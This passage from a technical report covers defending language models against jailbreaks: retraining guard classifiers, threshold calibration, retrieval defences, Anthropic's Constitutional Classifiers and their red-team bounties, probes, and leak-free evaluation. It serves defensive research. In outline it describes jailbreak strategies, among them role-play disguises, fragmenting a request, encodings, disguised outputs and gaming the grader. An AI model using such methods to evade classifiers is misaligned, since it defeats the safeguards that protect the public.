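The guard had the opposite fault on requests for help with gambling, catching only 42.6% of the harmful ones before retraining. After retraining, it caught 98.9%, and its false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. Sangfor built both the tests and the product, but it has published the test sets, so others can check the results.

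### How much the variants contribute

Peng and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning works simply because the guard trains longer on the new attack. They varied the number of generation attempts per strategy from zero to 1,000 and repeated examples to keep the training set the same size.

Attacks on the guard succeeded 12% of the time when it was fine-tuned with copies of the original attack and no variants, and about 1.3% of the time when it was fine-tuned with the full set. Both rates are averages over the seen strategies and the unseen variants. The guard trained on the same number of examples each time, so the difference must come from their variety. Variants roughly halved the attack success rate for regular expressions and for logistic regression, and hardly helped the suffix. Fine-tuning benefited most, likely because it is the only method that can change how the guard represents a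 prompt.

The choice of generator mattered less, with the strongest reducing attack success by about 40% compared with the weakest. A developer with a limited budget should probably buy more variants from a decent model before paying for a better one. The experiment stopped at 1,000 attempts per strategy, so it can't show when more variants stop helping.

### The training run

The recipe for fine-tuning is short:

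1. The developer combines the observed examples with their variants. In RapidResponseBench this came to about 6,000 attacks, or 5,000 for GPT-4o, where only five strategies worked.
2. The developer adds an equal number of harmless prompts.
3. The guard trains on this set once, using low-rank adaptation. The researchers used batches of 32, so the run took about 375 steps.
4. The developer resets the threshold.

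Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, saves computation by leaving the guard's original weights fixed and learning a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W it computes

W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows, and only A and B change during training. Peng and colleagues set r to 8 and α to 32. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, but its correction has only 65,536 adjustable numbers, or 0.4% as many. The small correction also limits how far the guard can move from its earlier behaviour. Training for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data, has a similar effect and gives the guard less opportunity to memorise variants that all descend from one prompt.

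Using equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts is a sensible default, but it doesn't account for what the guard already gets right. If the guard misses most gambling requests but handles harmless questions about gambling fairly well, most of its mistakes are in the harmful half of the batch. When Ming and colleagues add easy examples to the hard ones, they therefore allow more easy examples on the side where the guard is already strong, which keeps the retraining from overcorrecting. For gambling requests, the guard retrained this way had an F1 of 98.6 and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. When they allowed more easy examples on the weak side instead, F1 was 94.0 and the false positive rate was 8.0%. For role-play, the same reversal lowered F1 by only about one point, so the size of the benefit depends on the threat.

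### Resetting the threshold

Fine-tuning shifts a guard's scores, so the old threshold no longer gives the same error rates. Because half of the training examples are attacks, a far higher proportion than in real traffic, the new guard may give higher scores to every input.

Peng and colleagues corrected for this by recalibrating. They adjusted the threshold until the system refused as often as it had before training. To do the same, a developer scores a collection of harmless prompts with the old guard and finds the share f above the old threshold. The new threshold τ is the value that satisfies

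(number of harmless prompts with new score above τ) / (number of harmless prompts) = f.

Suppose the old guard flagged 50 of 10,000 harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.5 and caught 100 of 200 attacks. At the same threshold, the retrained guard flags 120 harmless prompts and catches 170 attacks. To bring the number of flagged harmless prompts back to 50, the developer sorts their new scores and sets the threshold between the 50th and 51st highest, at 0.68. At that threshold, the retrained guard catches 164 attacks. Of the 70 extra attacks it caught at 0.5, 64 were due to better scoring and six to blocking more prompts.

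The threshold should be calibrated on harmless prompts that the guard has never trained on. Peng and colleagues calibrated on the training set. The guard was trained to classify those prompts as harmless, so it scores them lower than it would score new ones. A threshold that flags 50 in 10,000 harmless training prompts might flag 80 in 10,000 new ones. This could explain why refusals on WildChat rose slightly even though the calibration was meant to hold them steady.

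The collection also has to be large. If 50 out of 10,000 prompts score above the threshold, the true false positive rate is probably between 0.4% and 0.7%. If 5 out of 1,000 do, the rate could be from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so the developer could more than double the number of blocked users without noticing.

### Keeping older attacks covered

Training a guard on a new attack may make it worse at detecting earlier ones, because it uses the same weights for both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. RapidResponseBench doesn't test for it, since the guard learns all six attack strategies in one run, while a real developer encounters them months apart.

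Training fewer of the guard's parameters can limit forgetting. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared low-rank updates with full fine-tuning on a small guard for a toll-road company's customer assistant. For each of ten new attacks, they trained the guard on about 50 examples and then tested it on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. The median F1 on these prompts was 85% after low-rank updates and 80% after full fine-tuning. Low-rank updates were slightly worse at catching the new attacks, as they caught only 90% of the test examples for one attack, while full fine-tuning caught every example of all ten.

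Yang and colleagues also updated a single guard on the ten attacks in turn, and concluded that it could still detect the earlier ones. Their test doesn't support this, because they measured detection of each attack only straight after training on it. The guard could have stopped detecting the first attack by the time it was trained on the tenth and still received a perfect score. The updates also contained only attacks, and the harmless test prompts were all in plain language, so a guard that had learned to block anything in an unusual format would have scored just as well.

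The more direct remedy is replay, which means including old examples in each new training run. In each round, Ming and colleagues discard the current guard's weights and train all the weights of the original base model on the data kept from all rounds so far. The developer can therefore undo a bad round by dropping its data and training again. The table gives the F1 for each threat at three points.

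| Threat, in order of arrival | Before any retraining | After its own round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

No threat's score fell by more than 0.6 points between its own round and the last. Scores on six general safety benchmarks also ended close to where they began or slightly higher, although one fell by four points in the gambling round before recovering. Replay need not require much extra training either. The six rounds added between 12,000 and 17,000 examples, while Sangfor's original guard had already trained on about 200,000.

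Replay did not prevent forgetting entirely. In the role-play round, ordinary training lowered scores on the four earlier threats by 1.5 to 2 points. The system then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning on all the accumulated data, with a larger penalty for missed attacks than for false alarms, and all four scores recovered. But the score on mathematical symbols, which the guard had not yet trained on, was 73.2 without this stage and 68.7 with it. This is only one case, but it suggests that extra training on known threats can make a guard worse at detecting an unknown one.

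Sangfor's system decides automatically what to do with each retrained guard. If the guard's F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates fresh data. If the F1 is at least 95 and no score on an earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points, it releases the guard. Any other guard goes to the reinforcement learning stage. The rule measures each drop against the previous version, so the score on a threat could fall 4 points in each of five rounds, 20 in all, without ever exceeding the limit. A developer who copies the rule should prevent this by comparing each score with the best that any version has achieved.

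### Retrieval instead of retraining

Retrieval avoids forgetting altogether, since adding an example to a collection doesn't change the others. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues for retrieval for this reason and because repeated fine-tuning is expensive. Its system puts examples of refusals into the main model's prompt, whereas Peng and colleagues put examples of attacks into the guard's prompt. Chen, Wei and colleagues started with 50,000 plain harmful requests, each with a refusal, and added 100 attacks for each new strategy, two of which came from RapidResponseBench.

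ReNeLLM's average success rate across three open models fell from 58.3% to 9.7%, and Skeleton Key's fell from 53.4% to 20.4%. With only 8 to 16 examples of either attack in the collection, the search nearly always found examples of the right attack. Many Skeleton Key attacks therefore seem to have succeeded even with several refusals of the same attack in the model's context.

Chen and colleagues didn't run a fine-tuned guard on the same attacks, so their claim to outperform one is untested. Their objection to the amount of training rapid response requires is also weaker than it sounds, because a single small guard can protect several models. They describe rapid response as fine-tuning the main model, which would mean a new training run for every model a company offers. Retrieval, meanwhile, nearly doubled the memory needed in their tests, from 30 to 59 gigabytes, and increased the time to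 answer a set of exam questions from 49 to 81 seconds.

Collections that hold only attacks also make the guard start refusing harmless prompts that resemble the attacks. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang et al., 2026) addresses this by storing attacks and harmless counterparts together. Each entry describes an attack strategy, when the guard should block a prompt that uses it, and which similar requests it should allow. For the museum attack, an entry might tell the guard to block the role-play if the exhibit label would contain working instructions, and to allow it if the label would only describe an object. When a prompt arrives, the system retrieves the closest entries, a language model discards those that don't apply, and the guard uses the rest to decide.

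On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and matching harmless tasks for AI agents, Membrane refused 7% to 14% of the harmless tasks. Other systems that store past cases refused 28% to 53%, and fixed guards refused 73% to 85%. Choi and colleagues also tested Membrane on a stream of attacks of a kind missing from its initial collection. Letting the collection grow during the stream improved the results in 11 of 12 tests, by up to 32 points on a combined measure of attacks refused and harmless requests allowed. However, the system learned from correctly labeled pairs, each containing an attack and a harmless counterpart. In live use, somebody has to supply these pairs and labels, just as for retraining. The fixed guards in the comparison had no training on the new attacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether retrieval is better than a retrained guard.

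Retrieval also depends on a new attack looking similar to a stored one. The retrieval-based guard in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) caught fewer jailbreaks when extra text was attached, because the text made them less similar to the stored material. A developer can test for this by adding irrelevant text to stored attacks and checking whether the search still finds the originals.

Mistakes are clearly easier to correct with retrieval. If an entry turns out to be mislabelled or planted by an attacker, the developer can delete it and it stops affecting results from the next prompt on, whereas a fine-tuned guard must be retrained.

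## Generating training data from a written policy

Every variant of the museum attack comes from a prompt that somebody used, but a developer can also generate training data without starting from an attack. The developer writes down what the classifier should block and allow, and a language model produces examples of both. Sharma and colleagues call such a list of rules a constitution, and Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on data generated from one.

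### New strategies and new harms

Whether a developer should start from a written policy or an observed example depends on what is new. The museum attack uses a new strategy to make requests that the developer already forbids. A policy listing forbidden subjects contains nothing about museum guides, so the developer needs the observed example, because more data generated from the policy would do little against the attack.

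When a developer starts blocking a subject that the system used to answer freely, there may be no attacks to collect, because nobody had a reason to disguise their requests. The undisguised gambling requests at Sangfor are an example. In such cases, a written rule is enough to start generating training data.

The two approaches also combine well. A developer can generate payloads from every rule in the policy and apply the observed attack's strategy, the museum disguise, to each of them.

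Anthropic worked from a list of this kind when it built a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency, attacked Claude for a year and then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency could not share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the two tested the classifier on several hundred synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

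The overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would flag none of those 80 about one time in eleven. On live traffic, the classifier did flag harmless conversations, some of them about news from the Middle East. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

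A developer can also skip the training data and have a model read the policy each time it judges a message. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that work this way. Changing the policy requires no retraining, so OpenAI recommends the method for harms that are still emerging and for developers with few examples. But this kind of safety reasoning takes a lot of compute, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better. A developer facing a new harm could therefore start with a model that reads the policy and train a dedicated classifier once the policy is stable.

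### From rules to training examples

Sharma and colleagues published the constitution they used for chemical weapons. The forbidden side covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the controls on them. The permitted side is much longer and includes school chemistry, cooking and household products. The pipeline turns these rules into training data in five steps:

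1. A language model writes queries for every category in the constitution. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless responses to the queries.
3. Another model reads the results and removes any refusals.
4. The developer transforms the examples by translating or paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), or putting them into known jailbreak formats. The transformations can also be combined.
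5. In automated red teaming, a model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks that carry the forbidden queries. For long attacks it first drafts an outline of the conversation and then fills in each stage.

One rule might produce this sequence:

[HARMFUL REQUEST D]

[HARMFUL REQUEST D, in French]

[a role-play] + [HARMFUL REQUEST D, in French]

The fourth step resembles the methods for generating variants of an observed attack, except that the developer chooses the disguises in advance from a list of known techniques. The data therefore covers a new disguise only if somebody adds it to the list or the red-teaming model happens to generate it.

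Red-teaming data helped the first version of the classifiers. The later ones, which Anthropic trained without it, learned about jailbreaks from the transformations alone.

The choice of generator matters more here than in proliferation, because there is no observed attack to imitate. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes open software for the same task, warns that a model asked just for "unsafe" examples follows its own safety training instead of the written policy. Such a model often produces harmless text, and a guard trained on that text blocks too much. Many models' licences also forbid training other models on their output. For *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset for testing guards, researchers used uncensored or lightly safety-trained models to generate violations one rule at a time, then rewrote each violation into a harmless example on the same topic.

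*BARRED* provides some evidence from outside Anthropic that policy-based data works. Its method divides a subject into separate dimensions, so that the generator covers all of it, and has several models debate whether each label is right. Removing either part made the data worse. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on data from the full method matched or beat much larger models on four tasks, including compliance with regulations and checks on agents' output. Those tasks are quite different from stopping a determined attacker, so the result is better evidence for the method of generating data than for its use in defending against attacks.

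### Predicting harm token by token

Anthropic's input classifier reads the whole prompt and then, like any language model, predicts the next words of a sentence stating whether the text is harmful. The output classifier must give a score after every token, while the main model is still writing, so Anthropic added a small layer called a value head that turns the classifier's internal state into a number.

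The training data labels only complete responses. Write y = 1 for a harmful response and y = 0 for a harmless one, and let pₜ be the classifier's estimate, after token t, of the probability that the complete response is harmful. Training minimises

L = λ·L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ).

The binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log pₜ for a harmful response and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, which limits how much training changes the model, and λ sets its weight. Because the sum runs over every token, the classifier has to give a high score even to the polite opening of a harmful answer, so it learns to predict whether a response will become harmful before the harmful content appears.

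Let zₜ be the value head's raw score and σ the function that converts it to a probability. The classifier's estimate during training is

pₜ = (1 − ω)·σ(zₜ) + ω·max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ)).

ω is 0 at the start of training, so each token's score counts separately. It rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training, and from then on only the highest score so far in the response counts. This matches how the system is used, where a single score above the threshold ends the response.

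Suppose a harmless response gets the scores 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If each score is judged separately, only the 0.8 is a bad error. Under the running maximum, the estimates become 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, so training penalises the spike three times. Using the maximum from the beginning can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token gets corrected, so Sharma and colleagues switched to it gradually. They also found that value heads classified less accurately than next-word prediction, but accepted the lower accuracy because the value head made it simpler to show answers as the model writes them.

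A classifier that eventually blocks a response may already have let the harmful part through. In a test of 10,000 responses to jailbreaks, the system blocked 96.7%. Each response caught by the output classifier was then cut off at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model judged 117 of these shortened responses to be harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts, which is a noticeable addition to the 3.3% that the system didn't block at all.

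*SentGuard* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed for frequent checks by checking after each sentence. A separate guard that checks every token needs one call per token and often judges fragments, while a guard that checks only the complete response has all the context but is too late to interrupt. The guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) learns to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a partial response are, instead of learning the label of the one continuation that happened. It intervened on time more often than a comparable guard trained to find the point where a response turns harmful.

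### People attack a prototype

Sharma and colleagues evaluated two systems in different ways. The first was a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to invite 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. The participants knew how the system was built. Each tried to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000.

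The researchers estimated from usage logs that the total effort was 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, so they report "over 3,000" hours. A grading model compared each answer with answers from a model that had no safeguards. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model. Nine answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports.

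Many of the successful reports exploited the grader more than the classifiers. Participants reworded questions until they looked innocent, or got the model to give very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected phrases. The answers therefore probably contained less useful information than these scores suggest.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was a serious weakness. No company could sell such a product, so the red teaming shows what an extremely cautious system can withstand. The researchers later replayed a tenth of the participants' queries against different configurations. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no refusal training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The initial rate was low, probably because so many participants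 had changed the meaning of the questions.

An improved set of classifiers, trained on the same weapons rules, did even better on these recorded attacks while refusing about 1.74% of production traffic. The prototype's excessive caution was evidently not needed to stop those prompts. But the participants had written them to get past the prototype, and might have found other prompts that worked if they had faced the improved version.

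Sharma and colleagues also estimated what partial success would be worth to an attacker. They assumed that a project has 50 steps and that each step works 95% of the time with full information and 50% with partial information. Their best participant got full information about 60% of the time, so each step works with probability

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

The attacker is (0.95 / 0.77)⁵⁰ ≈ 36,000 times as likely to finish with the unguarded model. The researchers put the difference at roughly five orders of magnitude and present it only as an illustration. The size of the difference depends heavily on the assumption that a single failed step ends the project. If the attacker can retry each step once, with an independent chance of success, the per-step probabilities become 0.9975 and 0.947, and the advantage falls to about 13 times.

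### Later classifiers meet synthetic attacks

For the second evaluation, Sharma and colleagues trained new classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. They generated jailbreaks for ten questions themselves, without outside participants, by combining published techniques, attacks from internal red teaming, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. They discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

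Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of these attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic says is not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than it first appears, because the test seems to have included attacks with familiar transformations too. According to Anthropic's announcement, the test used 10,000 prompts, but the researchers' held-out set, built using only techniques and transformations absent from the training pipeline, contained 5,681 attempts. The researchers also chose the classifiers' thresholds by maximising detection on their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives. If they used the same attacks to report the result,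 it will be somewhat too favourable.

Even the held-out attacks were new mainly to the input classifier. The output classifier caught them better than the familiar attacks, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that a response can still look familiar when the prompt is disguised in an unfamiliar way. Many of the held-out attacks also made the main model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

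When the same company writes the rules and generates both the training data and the test, the evaluation risks testing the classifier on patterns specific to the generator. *AdaGuard* (2026), which trains a guard to apply policies it has not seen, reduces one part of this risk. Its developers set aside 20 categories for testing before generating any policies, so no policy written for a test category could enter the training data. This tests the guard on new rules, but not on new attack strategies.

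### The public demonstration

In Anthropic's public demonstration, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It called another borderline because its author had to supply parts of the answer to the final question.

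The invited participants had found no universal jailbreak in a similar number of hours, but that doesn't mean the demonstration's classifiers were weaker. More than 13,000 people tried the demonstration, and they could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. A developer running a live service could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and patch a weakness.

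The strategies that worked best were familiar: encodings, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection. Participants succeeded with encodings even though Sharma and colleagues had trained their classifiers to flag coded communication. Including a strategy in the training data evidently does not cover every way of using it. Sharma and colleagues recommend combining their method with rapid response.

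### Reading the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues began Constitutional Classifiers++ by looking for weaknesses in the earlier design. They found that an attacker could scatter pieces of a request through a longer harmless text and have the model reassemble them, which defeated the input classifier. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier did not receive.

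Both methods make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but only 32.3% under one attack of this type and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability even less.

The researchers built their remedy, the exchange classifier, by running the existing input classifier on the whole exchange, which required no new training method. Participants found four jailbreaks against the older design that got the model to answer every question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. These took an average of 27 hours to find. Participants found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

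The researchers then put a small classifier in front of the larger one to reduce compute. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because the exchanges it flags go to the larger one instead of being refused. In the final system, the researchers replaced the small classifier with a probe. The table compares the four versions.

| System | Compute, with the older design as 100 | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Production traffic refused |
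|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system had a 0.05% refusal rate over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic ending on 1 January 2026. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But the 0.38% was the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, measured with different classifiers and thresholds. In the table, the refusal rate fell by about a third from the older design, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The saving in compute is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to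 the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. They found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries, the lowest rate of the four systems, but at the previous system's rate the expected number would be only 1.7. If discoveries are independent, the chance of finding one or none would be nearly a half at that rate, and about 12% even at the oldest system's rate. The result is good, but it cannot establish that adding the probe made the system harder to break.

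The bounty programme also missed some jailbreaks. Its participants found none that made the third system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### How the probes work

A probe is a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the numbers that model already computes while processing a conversation. It applies logistic regression to the activations at each token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

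Because the labels apply to whole exchanges, the opening of a conversation can have the wrong one. Imagine two exchanges that start with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the probe's estimate for that paragraph towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore gave more weight to tokens that the probe already considers harmful. They first averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. Writing z̄ₜ for the averaged score, the loss at each position gets the weight

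wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ).

For an exchange with only two positions, scoring −4 and 3, the weights are about 0.001 and 0.999. If the exchange is harmful, the probe incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, nearly all of the penalty comes from the mistaken score of 3. Leaving out either the weighting or the averaging made the probe worse.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges recorded during human red teaming, with every classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe that read all of the model's layers. This was almost as good as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than either alone, apparently because the two classifiers make different mistakes. Two separate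 classifiers agreed more often, so combining them helped less.

In production, the probe reads all exchanges and passes about 5.5% of them to the separate classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

### How much of the gain came from the data

Sharma and colleagues provide the best evidence that the synthetic data itself helps. They trained classifiers on different amounts of it and found that more data substantially improved detection when false positives were limited. Using more kinds of transformation generally helped too. Their classifiers also outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that was given only a prompt, even when the prompt included 32 training examples. That prompt briefly described the forbidden content instead of quoting the full constitution, so a more detailed prompt might have narrowed the gap.

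Cunningham and colleagues trained the probes on about a quarter of the available exchanges because using more brought no improvement. A probe only weighs activations that the main model has already computed, so it has much less to learn than a full classifier. A full classifier might keep improving beyond that point, and more varied data might still help the probe.

Most of the later gains came from the architecture. The exchange classifier had the same training as the input classifier it replaced, so any improvement came from letting it read the response as well. Compute use fell sharply because of screening traffic with little compute, newer underlying models and more efficient software. A developer whose classifier reads only the response will probably gain more from giving it the prompt as well than from generating another batch of synthetic attacks.

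Thresholds explain some of the most striking differences between systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks at a threshold that refused nearly half of all traffic, while the later systems had to keep refusals far below 1%. The final system was also tested with new questions and larger rewards, so even vulnerabilities per query are not strictly comparable.

Nobody has published an experiment that isolates the effect of the training data by training the same classifier once on policy-based examples and once on real attacks, then comparing the results at equal false positive rates. Anthropic's data may not be purely policy-based either. For the probe tests, its researchers used only exchanges from participants whose work had never been used to train classifiers, which implies that other participants' work had been.

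Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own products, and it also wrote the rules, chose the thresholds and designed the grading. Cunningham and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments without the company's models and data. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes also attacked various versions of the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank them in the paper but don't report their results separately. They warn other developers that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting, and they continue to pay people to attack their classifiers.

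## Testing the update on attacks it has not seen

A retrained classifier nearly always does well on examples from the batch it was trained on. The developer also needs to know how far the improvement extends beyond that batch, and no single test can measure this. Each test withholds something different from training, and a good result is evidence only that the classifier can handle attacks that differ from its training data in that way.

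### A test plan in order of difficulty

The table applies six tests to the museum attack, from easiest to hardest.

| Test | What the classifier faces | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| New payloads | The museum role-play with harmful requests absent from training | The classifier has learned more than the topics of its training requests |
| Unseen variants | The role-play in another setting, or with some words disguised | It catches reworkings about as large as the ones tested |
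| Held-out strategies | An encoding, when no training example used one | The training method carries over to strategies about this different |
| Held-out datasets | Attacks and harmless prompts that somebody else collected | The classifier does not depend on the style of the developer's own data |
| Later attacks | Attacks that appeared after the training data ended | It would have kept up with attackers over that period |
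| People attacking the updated system | Whatever the testers can devise | Attackers with similar skill, time and access would probably struggle too |

RapidResponseBench, with its unseen variants, stops at the second row.

The first two tests take minutes, so they suit an urgent patch. Testing on a held-out strategy takes longer because the developer has to train a separate copy of the classifier without that strategy. Nobody would release this copy, which lacks protection against a known attack, so the test evaluates the training method rather than the released classifier. At Sangfor, where a training run takes six hours and a whole update takes 16, holding out ten strategies in turn would take 60 hours. A developer can reasonably release the patch first and run the longer tests whenever the training method changes.

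### How variants leak across a random split

The usual way to make a test set is to shuffle all the examples and put aside a fifth of them. This fails when many examples descend from the same source. If each source has n variants and a share q of all variants goes into the test set, the chance that a given test variant has at least one sibling in training is about

1 − qⁿ⁻¹.

If 20% of the variants are randomly held out for testing and each source attack has two variants, a test variant has an 80% chance of having a sibling from the same source in the training set. With 20 variants per source, the chance is almost 100%. The classifier can then pass the test by memorizing the siblings, so the developer learns almost nothing about how it handles new attacks.

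*Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) measured this leak in a different field. The dataset contained 149,195 original Reddit posts and 113,081 variants made by swapping synonyms and deleting words. After a random split, 50.2% of the test records shared a source with a training record. In the three categories that contained variants, the figure was between 94.7% and 100%.

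Removing near-duplicates did not fully separate the test set from the training set. A standard search for overlapping word sequences flagged 29.1% of the test records, but 30% of the records it kept still came from the same post as a training record. The researchers solved the problem by first splitting the original posts into training and test sets, then adding the variants of training posts to the training set and discarding the variants of test posts. Nobody had recorded which post each variant came from, so they had to infer it from similarity. A developer can avoid this step by recording each variant's source from the start.

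Boulila and colleagues cite work by Hammad and Rababah, who found that F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 when they split the data by original post and oversampled only the training set.

Safety data can also leak through the payload. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which compares models that judge harmful answers, uses 16 chatbots' answers to the same questions. It keeps all the answers to a question on the same side of the split, because a judge trained on one chatbot's answer could recognise the question in another's. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, similarly keeps each prompt with its five dialect paraphrases.

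Each variant of a jailbreak has a source and a payload, so a strict split has to separate both. Suppose a developer combines each of 50 observed examples with the same 20 payloads, which gives 1,000 variants. Holding out 10 examples and 4 payloads leaves 40 × 16 = 640 variants for training and 10 × 4 = 40 for the strictest test. The other 320 share either a source or a payload with the training set, so they cannot go into the strictest test. However, 160 of them combine a familiar source with a new payload, and the first test in the plan needs these.

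A developer who has observed only one example of an attack cannot split the data by source. The developer can still hold back one method of generating variants, or ask a colleague who has not read the training data to rework the attack by hand. A second generator would also help, because the classifier may learn the style of the first generator's text.

### Holding out a strategy

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a detector could recognise types of jailbreak it had not trained on. The researchers collected about 1,480 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts, and added variants by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by swapping synonyms. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters. The fine-tuned model missed an average of 1.7% of jailbreaks over 30 random splits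 of the data.

The researchers next removed one type of jailbreak from training, tested the detector on that type, and repeated this for five types.

| Type held out | What the prompt does | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | Gives the model a part to play | 4% |
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 0% |
| Sudo mode | Claims to unlock unrestricted access | 0% |
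| Simulated jailbreaking | Asks the model to act as if its limits were gone | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | Gives moral reasons for breaking the rules | 8% |

The three middle types belong to one group, which the researchers call privilege escalation. When they held out one of these, the other two stayed in training, so the held-out attacks were more like unseen variants of attacks the detector had trained on. Ethical appeal had no related type in training, and the detector missed it almost five times as often as it missed jailbreaks on random splits. The researchers conclude that more distinct strategies are harder to detect.

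That conclusion is plausible, but it depends largely on one type of jailbreak, the ethical appeal. The labelled data contained only 10 ethical appeals, and the researchers assigned types to the remaining jailbreaks using classifiers that were just over 80% accurate. Some ethical appeals may therefore have stayed in the training data under another label, and some test prompts may have been ordinary role-plays. Both errors would make the test easier, so the true miss rate could be higher than 8%.

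A detector can sometimes catch attack strategies that were held out of its training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract an assistant's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was held out in turn, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks on average and flagged no harmless prompts. But all four families pursue the same narrow goal, so training on the other three probably gave the detector most of what it needed. A developer who reports a held-out result should also name the most similar strategy left in training, so readers can judge how hard the test was.

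### Holding out a dataset

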